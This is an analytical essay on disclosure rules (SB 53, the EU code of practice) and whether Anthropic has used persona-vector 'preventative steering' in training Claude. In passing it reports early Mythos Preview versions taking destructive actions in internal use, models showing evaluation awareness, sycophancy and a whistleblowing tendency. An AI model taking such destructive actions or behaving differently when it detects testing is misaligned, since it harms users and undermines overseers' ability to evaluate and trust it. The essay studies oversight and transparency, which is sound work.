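California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer releasing a new frontier model must publish its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their safety framework. These requirements do not include a description of training methods.

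The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks by an unsupervised model, or a model evading its developer's control. A technique that made Claude less sycophantic would normally be unrelated to these. If Anthropic relied on the technique to keep a model under control, its safety framework might have to mention the technique, but probably only in broad terms.

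SB 53 makes redactions easier to notice than omissions. A developer that removes a trade secret from a required document must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. It can leave out information the law doesn't require without saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So Anthropic could lawfully say nothing about preventative steering, but falsely denying its use might break the law if the denial were material to such a risk.

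Another California law requires developers to post documentation about the data they used to train a publicly available system, according to a summary reproduced by CalMatters, a news organization that hosts the text of state bills. That is closer to data screening, but a developer can describe a dataset without explaining how it scored each example. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier models, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so it can't explain what Anthropic included or left out in 2025 and 2026.

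The European Union requires more detail, but regulators receive most of it in confidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its documentation form includes a general description of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques" (recommended length 400 words), and an explanation of how and why the developer made its key design choices (200 words). Developers provide these only if the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, requests them, and the office must keep them confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

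Even a regulator who requested the form might not learn about preventative steering. The form's example of a good answer describes a model trained to predict the next word and then post-trained on human preferences for 10 passes through the data. An answer at that level of detail could leave out a vector added during one stage of fine-tuning.

For the most advanced models, the code's chapter on safety and security also requires the developer to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. On request, the developer must describe its safety mitigations in detail and explain why it chose them. The public version can be a summary that omits sensitive commercial information. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both this code and SB 53, so European officials may be able to find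 out whether Anthropic uses preventative steering as a safety mitigation. The public would have to rely on what Anthropic volunteers.

Anthropic publishes far more than SB 53 requires. The required items would fill a few pages, while the Mythos Preview card runs to about 245, so it is mostly up to the people who write the card whether to mention a particular tool.

### Why Anthropic might not mention a method

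Anthropic's silence about preventative steering could mean that the company never used it, tried it and gave up, keeps its use secret, calls it something else, or found that a method that needed fewer resources worked well enough. Silence is consistent with all five explanations, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

The evidence that Anthropic never used preventative steering comes from how the company fixes problems. After seeing early versions of Mythos Preview take destructive actions in internal use, Anthropic added reinforcement-learning environments that elicit and penalize such actions. In some of these, the transcript already contains the misbehavior when the model takes over, and the model learns to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. The company reports this training as its fix, although its researchers had found that steering along persona vectors such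 as "cautious" affected destructive actions. Similarly, Anthropic used vectors for evaluation awareness to test Opus 4.5, but tried to reduce that awareness by removing training data.

Anthropic's stated policy also fits poorly with preventative steering. The company says it fixes subtler alignment problems only once it is confident it understands the cause. It has deliberately left some problems alone, including Claude's tendency toward whistleblowing, because it hasn't done enough analysis. Preventative steering is attractive mainly because it lets a developer suppress a trait without knowing which training examples cause it. Anthropic could find the cause first and then steer, but once engineers know which data cause the trait, they can often just change the data.

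An abandoned trial would be much harder to detect. The published experiments offer possible reasons to abandon one, including the loss of some newly taught facts and the poor result in reinforcement learning, but these aren't evidence that Anthropic ever tried the method. The company does publish some failures, such as the reward-code error, which affected released models. A failed experiment on an internal model wouldn't affect a product, and the researchers might never write it up.

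Secrecy has the most direct support, because Anthropic acknowledges withholding information about training. The Alignment Risk Update notes redactions "for intellectual property protection" in its discussions of earlier models, training environments, training-data monitoring and the risk of overfitting to tests. Anthropic says it removes commercially sensitive text when the public benefit of publishing it wouldn't justify the disclosure. The redactions show that Anthropic's public account of training is incomplete, but nothing indicates that the missing text concerns steering. It could concern many other things, such as the number of environments or where the company bought them.

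Anthropic also renamed one of its methods after the Opus 4.6 card, changing "activation oracle" to "activation verbalizer" to avoid confusion with another group's supervised version. Searching the older card for the newer name would find nothing. Cross-references can also cause a search to miss a method. The Claude Opus 4.7 card, published nine days after the Mythos Preview card, refers to the Mythos Preview card for some of its methods instead of describing them again.

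Contrastive vectors are especially likely to appear under other names, because the subtraction that produces them is so simple. For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's researchers built refusal vectors from activations on harmful and harmless requests, and evaluation-awareness vectors partly from system prompts in a paper by Hua and colleagues. A tendency to refuse is close to a character trait, but the researchers didn't call the result a persona vector. The absence of that term is therefore weak evidence that the method wasn't used in testing. Preventative steering is easier to recognize under another name, because any accurate description would have to mention adding a vector during training.

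There is good evidence that Anthropic had alternatives that took less work, such as inoculation prompting. To track traits, it has automated audits of Claude's behavior, which in the Opus 5 card include a section on character traits. These audits can miss what a model doesn't express, but they directly measure the behavior that users will encounter. A company satisfied with them would have no particular reason to explain why it wasn't also measuring projections onto persona vectors.

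More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, Anthropic could have tried preventative steering on a small model, found that a prompt worked as well, and kept the comparison confidential. The strongest evidence is that Anthropic relied on changes to data, prompts and environments. No evidence specifically supports a secret or abandoned use of steering.

### Use and influence

Even where Anthropic reports using persona vectors, the 2025 paper may have made little difference, because its influence depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Anthropic had an 80% chance of testing Mythos Preview with trait vectors even if no fellow had worked on them. The paper could then have raised the chance by at most 20 percentage points. The card would contain the same citation whether or not the paper had changed Anthropic's decision.

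There are good reasons to think Anthropic would have had a similar tool. For years, researchers had been finding directions by contrasting activations. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, worked at Anthropic and studied the internals of its models. By the end of September 2025, about two months after the paper appeared, Anthropic was using contrasts between prompts to study evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Applying the same method to traits would have taken little extra work.

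The citation is ambiguous. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic links persona vectors to "our prior work", meaning the Fellows' paper. This shows where the researchers got their method, and perhaps whom they wanted to credit. But a team that already knew how to extract trait vectors would still have cited the paper as the most convenient published description.

The paper probably had more influence on the details. Its automated pipeline would have saved the Mythos Preview researchers some work assembling a large panel of candidates. Without the paper, Anthropic might have tested fewer traits or started later.

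The paper's influence on Claude's training is harder to establish. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting rest on the same idea, but the paper cannot have inspired Anthropic's first use of the prompts. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 with inoculation prompting before their release in May 2025, about two months before the paper appeared. If there was any influence, it may have run the other way, and Anthropic's experience with the prompts may have encouraged work on persona vectors.

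A fellowship can also influence a company through the people it trains. Runjin Chen, the paper's lead author, later co-wrote Anthropic's study of emotion vectors, and the company used those vectors on Mythos Preview. If the fellowship helped bring Chen to Anthropic, it contributed to that work, though the work would not count as a use of persona vectors.

### Disclosures that would settle the matter

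Most of these questions have short answers that Anthropic could give without revealing how to reproduce its training.

| Question | Disclosure that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Does Anthropic still test new models with persona vectors? | A list of the interpretability tools it used on each model, including those that found nothing |
| Has it tracked traits while training Claude? | Projections from successive snapshots of one model, with the dates of the readings |
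| Has it screened training data with the vectors? | Whether its data classifiers read text or activations, and which properties they score |
| Has a released model gone through preventative steering? | For a named model, whether engineers added trait vectors to its activations while updating its weights |
| Did Anthropic try the method and drop it? | A short account of the trial and why it ended |
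| Do persona vectors run on live conversations? | What each live probe detects, and whether the product ever changes activations |
| Did the paper change what Anthropic did? | Dated records of the first trait vectors that its staff extracted from Claude |

A useful denial that preventative steering was used in training Claude models would refer to adding vectors during weight updates, not just to reading activations. It would also specify which models and training stages it covered.

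Even if Anthropic wanted to keep the details secret, an outside reviewer could still say whether its redactions concern steering. Some external reviewers of the Alignment Risk Update will see the redacted text and comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. A reviewer could confirm that none of the redacted passages involves changing activations during training, without revealing what they do contain. That would make secrecy a less plausible explanation for the public silence, but only on the topics that document covers.

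The records on influence would need to go back further than the paper's publication. The fellows and their Anthropic mentor must have worked on the method for some time before publishing it, so a trait vector that staff extracted from Claude in June 2025 could have come from their project. Records from before the project began would be much better evidence that Anthropic didn't need the paper.
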